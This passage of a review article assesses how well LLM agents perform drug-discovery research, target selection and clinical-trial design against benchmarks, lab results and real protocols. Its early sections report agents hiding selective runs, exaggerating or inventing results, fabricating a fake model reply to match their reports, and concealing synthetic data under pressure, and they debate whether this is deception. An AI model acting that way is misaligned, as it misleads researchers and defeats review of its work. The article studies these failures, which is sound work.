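A number from the right experiment can also mislead. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Every number was real, but little of the claimed improvement remained once the researcher removed the effect of the selection. A reviewer could detect this only by counting the runs that the agent left out of its report.

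### Failures across 100 research tasks

Fei and colleagues examined every stage of an agent's research, not just the numbers. In August they released a benchmark of 100 tasks, most based on published papers in seven fields. The agent received the background and an unresolved question but not the paper's answer. Thirty tasks had a measurable goal and 70 were open-ended. Eight model and harness combinations each attempted every task, producing 800 runs.

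A judging agent then compared each report with the run's code, data and logs, looking for 45 kinds of failure. It flagged 12,712, or about 16 per run. The most common failures included these:

| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Found a serious flaw in its own work but did not fix it | 82.5% |
| Exaggerated the findings or hid negative ones | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that the method did not support | 77.5% |
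| Wrote code that differed from the method it described | 72.1% |
| Made a claim that no code or log supported | 60.5% |

In one run, an agent compared a simple model for predicting a building's energy use with a neural network. The network had barely learned anything, and the agent called the comparison "uninterpretable" in its own review. It still opened its abstract by claiming that the simple model's error was 22.4 per cent lower. The agent neither retrained the network nor added an ordinary baseline, though either would have been easy.

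Rates of unsupported claims were similar across all eight systems, although rates of invention varied widely. Fei and colleagues conclude that better models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and they attribute it to the models rather than the harnesses. Their experiment can't show that the models are the cause, because they ran each model in only one harness. On the preclinical tasks in TxBench-PP, changing the harness altered the same models' pass rates.

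On 50 runs, the judge found about 81 per cent of the failures that human experts had identified, compared with about 64 per cent for an ordinary language model that saw only the transcript. About 85 per cent of the judge's flags were correct. The totals therefore contain many errors, and they count a minor weakness the same as one that ruins a study. They are more useful for showing which failures recur than for estimating how many reports a researcher should reject.

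### How far the tests apply to assays and omics data

Most of these tasks come from machine learning and the physical sciences, but a few involve biomedical data. One SciIntegrity-Bench task required agents to find inherited genetic variants using specified versions of several programs. Yang and colleagues don't describe those runs individually, but 20 of the 21 runs in the task's category involved misconduct or flawed work, so at least six of the seven genomics runs must have. All seven models passed the hospital triage task.

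Fei and colleagues describe several biomedical failures in more detail. One task called for a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events such as heart attacks occur in two groups. Gemini 3.5 Flash simulated patients with and without heart disease but recorded no times, so no analysis of the data could have produced a hazard ratio. The agent then compared several possible predictors of disease, but its simulation had already determined which would do best.

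In a study of zinc in cancer cells, the same model correctly reported that healthy cells contain about 10 to 100 picomolar of free zinc, but its simulation gave them 0.46 picomolar. This mistake made the free zinc level in cancer cells look 640 to 1,300 times as high as normal. The researchers estimate that with a realistic baseline it would have been about 6 to 60 times as high.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a similar mistake when it rebuilt a method for predicting the body's internal time from gene activity and tested it on synthetic data. Its version predicted the same time for every sample and scored 16.7 per cent, no better than chance. The agent should have suspected its own code, but it concluded that the original method must exploit subtle patterns found only in real biological data.

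These cases suggest that comparing reports with records would help in computational biology, where the data and code are available. However, searching the records for individual numbers would be even less useful than in the physical sciences. A single gene-expression experiment can produce tens of thousands of fold changes and p-values, so almost any invented value would match one of them. The reviewer would also need to check that the number came from the gene, samples and comparison given in the report.

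The evidence is much more limited for laboratory assays. Fei and colleagues excluded papers based purely on laboratory experiments because their agents could not have run the experiments. In an assay, an agent's records usually begin with a file exported from an instrument. If a technician swapped two samples before that, the report could match the file and still describe the wrong compound. Only the laboratory's own records or a repeat experiment could reveal the swap.

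### The dispute over "deception"

Some researchers would reserve the word "deception" for a model that represents the truth internally and hides it. On this view, an agent that loses track of which numbers are synthetic has made an error, even if its report is misleading. Alfaqeeh and colleagues similarly treat fabrication as a question of intent, but misattribution as a problem of record-keeping. They cite earlier experiments in which models strategically misreported their own actions, and a benchmark that measures whether a model states what it believes, separately from whether it is accurate.

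The opposing view is that researchers should act on a mismatch between a model's report and its log without waiting to learn the cause, and there are good reasons to do so. A chemist who spends six months on a compound because of a false result loses that time whether the model hid the error or failed to detect it. She also cannot inspect the model's intent, but she can compare its report with its log.

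Yang and colleagues call the failures misconduct and describe some of the false evidence as "designed to resist surface-level review", which implies a purpose. But they also explain the failures by language models' tendency to fill any gap, which requires no purpose.

Logs can sometimes show that the truth was available to the agent. The agent in the energy study wrote in its own review that its comparison was uninterpretable. Anyone who read that far could find this, so the case looks more like carelessness than concealment. The experiment on pressure is more suggestive of concealment, because the same models admitted their substitutions much more often without instructions to keep going. But two explanations would produce the same logs. The models may have recognised the synthetic data in both conditions and concealed it under pressure, or the instructions may have led them to write the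 sort of report a successful project would produce, without any internal representation that it was false.

Comparing an agent's report with its logs can show whether an analysis ran and often which result a number came from, but not what the model represented while writing the report or whether the analysis was scientifically sound. The model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what it represented, since false claims in a reasoning trace can have little effect on the answer.

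The dispute affects which remedy will last. If agents are careless, requiring them to check each claim against their files could remove many errors, but an agent that was hiding something could falsify the files too. When Qwen3.5 had no access to the commercial model it had been told to use, it wrote a fake reply from that model, with a message number and usage statistics, and saved it in the results folder. A reviewer comparing the report with that file would have found that they matched.

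## Target selection checked against laboratory evidence

Laboratory tests are a stronger check on a model's proposals than its own records, because an agent can make its files agree with its report but cannot make an ineffective drug kill cancer cells in a dish. The tests are slow and expensive, so researchers usually test a few proposals and learn little about the rest.

### What justifies a target

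Before committing to a target protein, researchers look at evidence from human genetics, where the body makes the protein, and what happens when experiments block it. They also ask whether a drug could act on the protein (tractability) and what harm that might do.

Genetic evidence is valuable because it comes from people. Mendelian randomisation compares people who inherited different versions of a gene, roughly as a trial compares people who received different treatments. *Reviewing the Computational Landscape of Drug Repurposing* (Mou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of the genes for the proteins targeted by sulfonylureas, a class of diabetes drugs. The study linked the glucose-lowering effect of these genes to a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease. Mendelian randomisation needs genetic variants with strong effects, and its results often cover only people of European ancestry.

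Expression data show which cells make a protein and how much. A protein that is abundant in diseased tissue may cause the disease or result from it. Perturbation experiments help distinguish cause from effect by removing or blocking the protein. If cancer cells die after researchers disable a gene, those cells need the gene, but healthy cells may need it too.

To assess tractability, chemists often study the protein's three-dimensional structure, which may itself be a prediction, to see whether a drug could bind it. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) reports that AlphaFold 3, a widely used structure predictor, can invent structure in regions of a protein that have no fixed shape, although its low confidence scores can warn the user.

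An LLM can introduce errors at any of these points. For example, it might turn an association between a stretch of DNA and a disease into a claim that a particular gene there causes the disease. Anyone who reads the cited study can catch this error.

Confusion between isoforms, different versions of a protein made from the same gene, is harder to notice because papers often use one name for all of them. A model could correctly report that scarred lungs contain a lot of protein X, then retrieve the structure of an isoform that lungs don't make. Chemists might then design a drug for a pocket that the patients' isoform lacks. They would probably discover the mistake when they tested the drug on lung cells.

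An omitted negative result can go unnoticed for much longer. If the model leaves out the mouse experiment on protein X, the team may not discover the problem until it repeats the experiment or a trial fails.

### Proposals tested in the laboratory

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025), Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues asked GPT-4 for pairs of existing drugs that would work together against breast cancer cells. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), Gottweis, Weng and colleagues used Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's group of agents running on Gemini 2.0, to find drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and targets for liver scarring. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) describes how Stanford's Virtual Lab project used a team of agents to design nanobodies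 (small antibody-like proteins) against new COVID-19 variants.

| Project | Proposed | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, drug pairs, first round | 12 | 12 | 3 scored higher than two standard pairs of cancer drugs |
| GPT-4, drug pairs, second round | 4 | 4 | 3 did more than the better drug alone |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs | 30 top-ranked | 5 | 3 reduced the survival of leukaemia cells |
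| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence | Ranked list | 3 | 1 did so |
| Co-Scientist, liver-scarring targets | Ranked list | 3 | Drugs against 2 reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue without harming cells |
| Virtual Lab, nanobodies | 92 | 92 | 2 bound both the newer variants and the original virus |

The breast-cancer study scored each pair by how much more effective it was than the better of its two drugs alone. The standard pairs were easy to beat. One scored 1.02 and the other −2.59, which means the second was less effective than one of its drugs alone. GPT-4 had chosen these pairs too, which the researchers concede may have been unwise. It chose them because doctors commonly use them, not because the drugs are known to reinforce each other. Eleven of GPT-4's 12 proposals did score above both of the pairs it had named as harmless. But the researchers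 did not test random pairs of approved drugs, so nobody knows how many of those would have done as well.

For the second round, the researchers gave GPT-4 the first-round results and let it also include cancer drugs. Three of its four new pairs included disulfiram, an alcoholism drug that had already proved highly toxic to the cancer cells on its own. The researchers also retested three successful first-round pairs, but not the highest-scoring pair, itraconazole and atenolol. All three scored above zero again.

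Some of GPT-4's reasons for pairing drugs could not have applied in a dish. It proposed adding cimetidine to disulfiram because cimetidine reduces stomach acid, and furosemide to mebendazole because furosemide reduces sodium reabsorption in the kidneys. The cimetidine pair failed, but the furosemide pair had a small positive score. A successful test therefore supports the proposed pair but does not show that the model's explanation was right.

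One of Co-Scientist's first three successes was binimetinib, a melanoma drug. In three of the four leukaemia cell lines, concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar halved the cells' viability, while cells without leukaemia needed much higher concentrations. But in an earlier phase 2 trial, binimetinib alone had shown limited benefit in heavily pretreated patients whose leukaemia had mutations in RAS genes. Co-Scientist suggested using it as an initial treatment instead. In a later analysis, however, it recommended binimetinib for frail, heavily pretreated patients, who resemble those in the trial, because the drug avoids some interactions with antifungal medicines.

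Of the drugs without earlier evidence, only KIRA6 succeeded. It was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against the non-leukaemia cells. Two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the non-leukaemia cells, so a treatment would have to be limited to certain patients. Gottweis and colleagues also tested seven drug combinations. Most of the effects in one cell line were synergistic, but in a second line some drugs worked against each other. The researchers describe all these experiments as preliminary.

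### A match with a company's drug

The Stanford group's newer system, the Virtual Biotech, appeared in *Science* on 17 September 2026. It has no laboratory results yet, but the group plans to test some of its targets, according to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*. The support so far comes from past trials and from a resemblance to another company's drug.

The system's agents collected data on 55,984 clinical trials and looked for features that successful targets share. Drugs were 40 per cent more likely to move from phase 1 to phase 2, and 48 per cent more likely to reach the market, if their targets were concentrated in particular cell types and had genes that tend to be either on or off rather than active at intermediate levels. These increases are relative, so if 10 per cent of other drugs reached the market, 14.8 per cent of these would. People had already chosen these targets,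 so the association doesn't show that picking a new target by these features would produce the same gain.

The agents also proposed treating lung cancer with an antibody that carries a toxic drug to cells bearing the protein B7-H3. They used only information from before January 2025. In August 2025 a large drug company announced a drug based on the same approach, and American regulators later gave it breakthrough status, which speeds up development. Vanguardia's *Una flota de agentes de IA podría acelerar el descubrimiento de fármacos* reports that James Zou, who leads the Stanford group, called this very good independent corroboration.

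The match is weaker evidence than it appears. A company could not choose a target, make an antibody drug and obtain promising results in eight months, so its programme must have begun before the cutoff. Published work on B7-H3 may have led both the company and the agents to the same idea. A fairer test would count every target the system proposed by a certain date, including the unsuccessful ones. The project's website, Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, describes the system's analyses as hypotheses that need further testing.

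### What testing only the best proposals hides

Co-Scientist gave the oncologists 30 drugs, of which five were tested and three worked. That is a success rate of 60 per cent among the tested drugs, but the rate for all 30 could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if none of the other 25 works, to 93 per cent, if they all do.

Oncologists chose the five drugs from the 30, favouring those that act on several processes known to matter in leukaemia, and they could draw on earlier evidence. If only six of the 30 drugs worked, a random choice of five would include one on average, but a good oncologist might find three. The 60 per cent success rate therefore reflects the oncologists' judgement as well as the model's output. Even if the five had been picked at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 15 to 95 per cent because the sample is so small.

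People did some of the filtering at Stanford too. John Pak, who worked on the laboratory tests of the nanobodies, told The Stanford Daily that laboratory scientists had to pick out the interesting recommendations because the agents lacked information about the available equipment. His colleague Kyle Swanson said the agents were "too agreeable with each other", which made them poor at filtering each other's ideas.

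To separate the model's contribution from the experts', researchers could test some of the model's proposals that the experts rejected, and some drugs that experts chose without the model. They should not tell the laboratory staff how each drug was chosen.

### Scoring proposals against databases

Researchers can check many proposals more cheaply against existing data, without experts choosing among them. *HypoEvolve* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses such data to evaluate a system of the same name that looks for new cancer uses of existing drugs. The system runs on GPT-5.4-mini and begins with six hypotheses drawn from the literature. The model compares them in pairs, then combines or alters the better ones to produce six more. The system keeps the best six of the 12 and repeats the process for three generations. It submits one final answer, which the researchers score only afterwards.

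One score uses DepMap, a collection of experiments in which scientists disabled genes in cancer cells with CRISPR and measured how much the cells depended on them. For each drug, the researchers calculated:

score = highest value, among the drug's targets, of (dependency in this cancer − typical dependency across cancers)

The subtraction is essential because the raw score is high for any target that cells of many cancers need. Without it, answering "thalidomide" every time would have come first or tied for first in 30 of 31 cancer types. The subtraction lowered thalidomide's score for acute myeloid leukaemia from 1.0000 to 0.0040, while imatinib, an established treatment for chronic myelogenous leukaemia, still scored 0.9674 for that disease.

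HypoEvolve averaged 0.171 across 26 cancer types. Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several lines of reasoning and keeps the best, scored 0.115, and asking the model once scored 0.039. On Open Targets, a database that rates the evidence linking targets to diseases, HypoEvolve scored 0.426, compared with 0.329 for Tree of Thoughts.

The system seems to choose more relevant targets than the alternatives. However, imatinib's high score shows that a model can do well by remembering established treatments. The same is true of Open Targets, which includes clinical evidence. Disabling a gene also differs from giving a drug, which may only partly block the protein or never reach the tumour. And the system had to choose from a list of 61 drugs, so it could not invent one. Liu and colleagues did no new experiments, which they say are needed to establish any benefit to patients.

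### Judging evidence about drug response

Someone choosing a target also needs to know how much one experimental result should change her mind. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge this. The researchers, most of them at the company Edison Scientific, built about 96,000 questions from real data on drug effects in cancer cells, gene-disabling experiments and human genetics. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 related results and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true.

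The researchers used the Brier score, the average of (p − outcome)², where p is the model's probability that a hypothesis is true and the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better. Half the hypotheses were true, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not beat that score by a significant margin, but they could still rank hypotheses. Claude would give a random true hypothesis a higher probability than a random false one about 75 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol would do so 74 per cent of the time. Their rankings of hypotheses are therefore more useful than the probabilities they state.

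The models' probabilities were generally too low. The test's design may partly explain this, because the researchers artificially balanced true and false hypotheses. Most drugs do not affect most genes, so a low starting estimate could be sensible in ordinary research. Telling the models to start from 50 per cent modestly improved their probabilities but made their rankings worse.

The models also overreacted to individual results. For example, a model might raise its estimate from 50 to 80 per cent after one experiment, which moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. If the data justified only half that change on the researchers' logarithmic scale, the odds should be 2:1, or 67 per cent. On the drug data, the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way, and both commercial models gave too much to broad summaries of activity across all genes. A drug team would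 normally consider results from similar drugs more informative than those summaries.

Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model on such questions, rewarding it for accurate probabilities. The best version had a Brier score of 0.177. When they left one type of data out of the training, that version still gave sensible probabilities for that type but lost much of its ability to rank the hypotheses. A company would probably need to train such a model on the kind of evidence the company uses.

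### Accurate citations from a biased literature

A model can describe every paper correctly and still give a false picture, because scientists publish successes more readily than failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, an April 2026 preprint by Sungmin Lee, collects earlier measurements of this bias. Among more than 4,600 papers from many fields, the share reporting positive results exceeded 80 per cent after 1999 and peaked at 88.6 per cent in 2005. In psychology, 96 per cent of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44 per cent of those that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. Another study found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results from a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation.

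Suppose 12 laboratories test whether blocking protein X reduces scarring, and three find that it does. Those three all publish their results, but only three of the other nine do. A model that reads every published paper will find three positive results and three negative ones, and will report that the evidence is evenly split, although blocking X failed in nine of the 12 laboratories. If the researcher expects blocking X to work and the model favours evidence that agrees with her, she may see only the positive papers.

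Some of the positive papers will also be wrong. A scientist at Avicenna, a company developing its own machine-learning methods for drug design, argues in a BioSpace opinion article that irreproducible results undermine models that look for new connections in the literature. Often, the fault in a paper is found only after another laboratory has done a great deal of work. When a model combines two papers to propose a target, both papers have to be right. If one is wrong, a knowledge graph built from the same papers would contain the same false link.

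Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss paywalled work and unpublished failures. They hope to build agents that trace each claim to a specific figure or dataset. Such tracing would expose misquoted papers and might help readers spot weak data, but it can't recover unpublished experiments.

Lee proposes an experiment to test whether this literature makes models too optimistic. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and give several LLMs only what was known when each trial began, such as the drug, disease, phase and design. Each model would estimate the chance of success, and the researchers would compare its estimates with the outcomes. They would then repeat the test after showing the models related successes, failures or both. Lee expects the predictions to get worse when the models see only successes.

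The experiment is worth doing, but the researchers should use trials too recent to be in the models' training data. They should also test for optimism by comparing a model's average estimate with the actual success rate. Lee's main measures, how well a model ranks the trials and what probabilities it gives to those that failed, don't establish optimism. If 30 per cent of trials succeed and a model gives every trial a 30 per cent chance, it gives the failures that chance too without being optimistic. The low probabilities in the study by Igoe and colleagues are a reason to doubt that models are optimistic about every kind of experiment, though those models were given data instead of a trial plan.

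### How much harm a false lead does

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues argue that a hallucination can be useful if it suggests a new hypothesis, because an experiment can test that hypothesis. Burger (2026), in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, accepts much of this argument. He writes that following a hallucinated hypothesis may waste time and money, but so may following a student's mistaken hunch or an unreliable paper.

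He is more concerned about generated data that replace measurements. For instance, biologists might use a model to fill in missing values or to create healthy samples to compare with patients' samples. A hallucination then becomes part of the evidence, and no later step in the analysis is designed to test it. The agents that invented data when they found an empty file also put generated data in place of measurements, and some did not disclose it.

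Burger thinks researchers can use some generated data safely. For example, if a model makes healthy samples more varied than real ones, a difference between patients and healthy people will be harder to detect. Researchers may then miss a real effect, but they are less likely to report a false one. Burger recognises that this argument assumes the generated data have the right average. If real healthy people have 10 units of protein X and the generated samples have 8, patients with a normal level of 10 will appear to have 25 per cent too much. A researcher who lacks real samples may be unable to check for this bias.

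Experiments are also an imperfect filter for hypotheses. A laboratory test might detect 80 per cent of good targets and wrongly pass 5 per cent of bad ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are good, 80 good and 45 bad ones pass, so 64 per cent of the passing targets are good. If only 10 of the 1,000 are good, 8 good and about 50 bad ones pass, and the share falls to 14 per cent. A model that produces many more bad proposals can therefore send more false leads into development, even if the laboratory tests every proposal. Passing a test in cells also does not guarantee success in patients, as binimetinib's earlier trial shows.

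The loss may be larger when a model rejects good targets, and experiments on the chosen targets will never reveal it. Burger notes that any screening method risks wrongly discarding candidates. But an LLM can screen far more candidates than a person, so one mistaken assumption can remove many of them.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 possible targets are good and that a model selects 100, including 20 of the good ones. The laboratory finds that 20 per cent of the selected targets work, four times the rate expected from choosing at random. The model has also rejected 30 of the 50 good targets, but the company would have to test some of the 900 rejects to discover this. Only one in 30 rejects is good, so the company would need to test about 90 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one, which would cost almost as much as testing the 100 selected targets.

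## Trial designs checked against real protocols

A laboratory can test a proposed target in a dish, but the only full test of a trial's design is to run the trial. Researchers therefore usually evaluate LLMs' design choices by comparing them with existing protocols or with rules written by experts.

### What a protocol fixes

A protocol settles the main decisions before the first patient joins, so that nobody can quietly change them later to suit the results. Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025), in *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, put the usual length at 50 to 100 pages, covering about 20 to 40 topics. For a drug against lung scarring, the most important choices might look like this:

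| Choice | Example | What a bad choice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with scarring on a scan and reduced lung capacity | Leave out people who would later take the drug |
| Arms | The drug or a placebo, each added to standard treatment | Make it impossible to tell what caused an improvement |
| Dose | 50 milligrams once a day | Harm patients, or give them too little to work |
| Endpoint | Change in lung capacity after a year | Measure something that matters little to patients |
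| Sample size | 175 people in each arm | Miss a real benefit |
| Analysis plan | Compare the average change, counting everyone who was randomised | Make a chance difference look like a benefit |

Each amendment to a protocol after a trial has started costs millions of dollars and delays the trial by months, according to *AutoTrial* (2023), which describes an early model for drafting eligibility criteria.

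### Choosing a design for a first cancer trial

The main purpose of a phase 1 cancer trial is to find a dose. In the traditional "3+3" method, three patients receive the same dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three receive a higher one. If one has a serious side effect, three more patients receive the same dose, and if two or more do, the doctors stop raising it. In newer methods such as the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), doctors compare the share of patients with serious side effects against preset limits, then raise, keep or lower the dose.

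Both the methods and the goal of dose-finding cancer trials have changed. Through Project Optimus, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved these trials from seeking the highest dose patients can tolerate towards seeking the dose with the best balance of safety and benefit. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TrialDesignBench*, concluded that old protocols could no longer serve as an answer key. For each of 617 cancer trials, they used a decision tree based on current methods to work out a reference design, which experts then checked.

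The researchers asked Claude Opus 5, GPT-5, o3, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick to recommend a design type for each trial, given three levels of information. The first was a basic description of the trial. The second added details from the protocol, such as how long doctors would watch each patient for serious side effects. The third added factors that protocols rarely state and experts have to infer, such as how quickly patients will join relative to that period. In two further versions, the models also had to work through the decision tree.

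| Information given | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 43.6% | 22.5% |
| Description and protocol details | 61.4% | 30.7% |
| Description, details and inferred factors | 80.6% | 53.1% |
| Description, details and decision tree | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| All of these | 86.8% | 72.8% |

The ordinary accuracy figures, averaged over the five models, overstate how well the models did. At least 69 per cent of the trials call for the same type of design, so a program that always chose that type would have beaten the models' average at the first two levels. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the success rates for each type, so rare types count as much as common ones. But two of the types have only one trial each, so a single answer can move a model's balanced accuracy by 14 points or more.

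When given all the information, the models had the same factors and rules used to produce the reference answers, so most of their remaining errors were failures to apply those rules, not gaps in medical knowledge.

The most common mistake concerned late side effects. A standard design assumes that doctors have observed every patient for the full follow-up period before they choose the next dose. If patients join too quickly for this, the team must either keep pausing recruitment or raise the dose before late side effects have had time to appear. A "time-to-event" design allows for this by using partial information from patients still under observation.

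When a protocol doesn't say how long to wait before raising the dose, the decision tree uses the ratio:

W/I = observation period / time between new patients

If doctors watch each patient for 28 days and a new patient joins every 7 days, the ratio is 4, the minimum for a time-to-event design. If a new patient joins every 14 days, the ratio is 2 and a standard design is enough. The models answered the question about late side effects wrongly in 26 per cent of cases without the inferred factors and in 12 per cent with them. This question produced more wrong answers than all the others in the decision tree combined.

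The models also confused single-drug trial designs with combination designs. A team that adds a new drug to a standard medicine whose dose is already known has only one dose to find, but models sometimes recommended a search for two. They made the opposite mistake too, recognising only 20 to 45 per cent of the trials that needed a combination design. The distinction is evidently difficult, because when experts rechecked the 51 trials first labelled as combinations in the benchmark, they moved 31 to single-drug designs.

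Only six of the 617 reference designs look for the best balance of safety and benefit. The decision tree takes each trial's goal from its stated objective, and most of these trials set out to find the highest tolerable dose. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can choose a modern method for that older goal, but hardly tests whether it would choose to balance safety and benefit instead. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their tree represents one expert workflow and is no substitute for a biostatistician.

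### Recognising a past trial's design

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and developing large language models using one million clinical trials*, used past trials as the answer key. They built TrialPanorama, a collection of 1.6 million trial records, and drew multiple-choice questions from it. The model reads a trial's title and summary, then picks the trial's real arms, eligibility criteria or endpoints from four options. The wrong options come mostly from other trials cited in the same Cochrane review, a systematic review of medical evidence.

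OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, chose the right trial arms 89.0 per cent of the time, the right eligibility criteria 84.4 per cent and the right endpoints 69.1 per cent. The researchers also trained two small open models on TrialPanorama, and the better one scored 90.0, 87.1 and 78.2 per cent. None of the models tested is among the current leading models.

These scores probably overstate how well the models could design a trial. A title often names the drug and sometimes the comparison, so a model can find the right arms by matching words. Endpoints are harder to guess from a title, which may be why the models scored lower on them.

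Sample size was harder still, although the question stated the expected effect, significance level, power and expected dropout rate. These inputs largely determined the answer, and ordinary statistical software can do the calculation exactly. GPT-4o's answers differed from the real figure by 452 people on average, and the best specially trained model's by 356. A few very large trials can dominate such an average, so it doesn't show how far off a typical answer was.

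In one task, the models had to predict whether a trial would end early, which tested them against what happened in the trial rather than what its designers chose. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 59.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and the best specially trained model reached 74.3 per cent. No model identified the reason for an early end more than about 31 per cent of the time.

A multiple-choice test also can't show whether a model would have thought of the right answer by itself. Das, Kero and colleagues (2026), in *POET*, came closer to testing this by hiding one inclusion criterion from a real trial and asking GPT-4.1 to supply it. Another run of the model scored how similar each suggestion was to the hidden criterion, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (equivalent). GPT-4.1's first suggestion averaged 0.54, or 1.39 when the researchers told it which category the missing criterion belonged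 to, such as laboratory results.

For rare criteria, the scores were only 0.15 without the category and 0.50 with it. Das and colleagues point out that clinicians remember the common criteria well and mostly need help with the rare ones, so the model was weakest where help was most needed. However, a suggestion could score 0 and still be a sensible addition to the trial.

### Studies of drugs already in use

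Researchers use health records and insurance claims to study the use and safety of marketed drugs. These pharmacoepidemiologic studies also need protocols. Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, tested models on 46 such protocols from European and American regulators' collections, comparing GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with two small models that had extra biomedical training.

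The models answered nine questions about each study, including its basic design, the date on which to begin following each patient, the drug exposure, the outcome and the length of follow-up. The most successful prompts used a "least-to-most" method, which breaks the work into steps and lets later answers build on earlier ones. On protocols from one of the European collections, GPT-4o with these prompts had a median score of 4 out of 5 for agreement with the real protocol on eight of the nine questions.

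The same method sometimes produced very low scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an early mistake had carried over into later answers. If a model chooses the wrong starting date, for instance, its follow-up period will also be wrong. The explanation is reasonable and fits the reviews of drug-discovery agents, but the researchers inferred it from the pattern of scores. They did not correct the early answers to see whether the later ones improved.

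All the models did badly at ontology coding, which means assigning diseases, drugs and procedures the standard codes that databases use. DeepSeek-R1 had the best result, agreeing with the protocol 28.6 per cent of the time on a classification of drugs. On some other coding systems, the models almost never or never agreed with the protocols.

A wrong disease code can ruin a study even when the written plan is correct. In the international disease classification ICD-10, E11 means type 2 diabetes and E10 means type 1. If the plan describes people with type 2 diabetes but the model supplies E10, the database will return the wrong patients, and a reviewer who reads only the written plan won't notice the error. Zhang and colleagues recommend using fixed dictionaries and rules for this step instead of a model's free text.

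They also conclude that biomedical training may not be enough for this work, since the two biomedical models did worse than the general ones. But the biomedical models had only 8 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, so their size may explain the difference. In the TrialPanorama tests, 8-billion-parameter models trained on trial records outperformed GPT-4o.

### Earlier tests with GPT-4

Several older studies used versions of GPT-4. Their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform, but they show that results depend heavily on what researchers choose to measure.

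In *Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design*, Jin, Ong and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4-Turbo to design 20 randomised trials. Overall, its choices matched those in the real trials 72 per cent of the time. It did best on the treatments in each arm (93 per cent) and the age and sex of the participants (88 per cent), and much worse on eligibility criteria (55 per cent) and outcomes (53 per cent). The prompt had already named the treatment being tested, which must have helped the model match the treatments in each arm.

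The designs shared very little wording with the originals, scoring only 0.04 out of 1 on BLEU, which counts overlapping strings of words. *Clinical Trials Protocol Authoring using LLMs* (2024) used BLEU as one measure of how well GPT models wrote protocol sections. This kind of score penalises a good design that is worded differently from the original, and it would barely fall if a model copied a sentence but changed "include" to "exclude".

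Shin and colleagues had GPT-4o review 15 existing protocols and their analysis plans. It identified the correct sample size in 14. For one trial, it described an endpoint that a later version of the analysis plan had changed. For another, it reported a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, when the plan specified a one-sided test. GPT-4o scored its own reviews at 95 per cent for clinical interpretability, while Grok 3, a model from another company, scored them at 53 per cent.

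Markey, El-Mansouri and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to riches*, had GPT-4 write eligibility and endpoint sections for trials in 14 diseases. On its own, the model used medical terms correctly more than 99 per cent of the time but scored just over 40 per cent for "clinical thinking and logic". Its draft for a phase 3 tuberculosis trial excluded people with HIV, diabetes, liver disease or kidney disease. Under the regulatory guidance, such trials should include people with HIV, because so many of them get tuberculosis, and should include the other groups where feasible. A trial that followed GPT-4's draft would have provided no evidence about many patients who need the drug.

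When retrieval supplied the model with regulatory guidance, trial records and papers, its logic score roughly doubled and nearly 80 per cent of its references were correct and appropriate. According to the paper's abstract, both scores rose from about 40 per cent or less, but according to its results section, the referencing score had no starting value because GPT-4 alone did not supply references.

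Part of the improvement in logic is to be expected, because the score counted how many of the guidance's recommendations appeared in the text and the model had just received that guidance. GPT-4 also did part of the scoring, and all the researchers worked for Boston Consulting Group, which funded the study and advises drug companies.

Retrieval can also narrow what a model checks. *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information* describes a protocol review in which plain GPT-4o flagged a problem with testing several secondary endpoints, which makes a positive result by chance more likely. The retrieval system, which relied on a single FDA guideline, did not highlight the problem.

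### Why agreement is not correctness

Real protocols contain poor choices, so a model that reproduced one exactly would get full marks despite repeating its mistakes. Shin and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 protocols submitted to the Gates Foundation, a large funder of trials. Reviewers made a median of 28 recommendations per protocol and rated almost half of them high priority. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) notes that avoidable amendments have become more frequent as protocols have grown more complex.

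In Jin and colleagues' test, some of the registered trials had serious safety or ethical problems that GPT-4's designs avoided, and the accuracy score would have counted those improvements as errors. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that their answers represent historical practice, not necessarily the best design. Training a model on past trials, as they did, may therefore teach it poor practices, such as excluding patients who are inconvenient to study, along with good ones.

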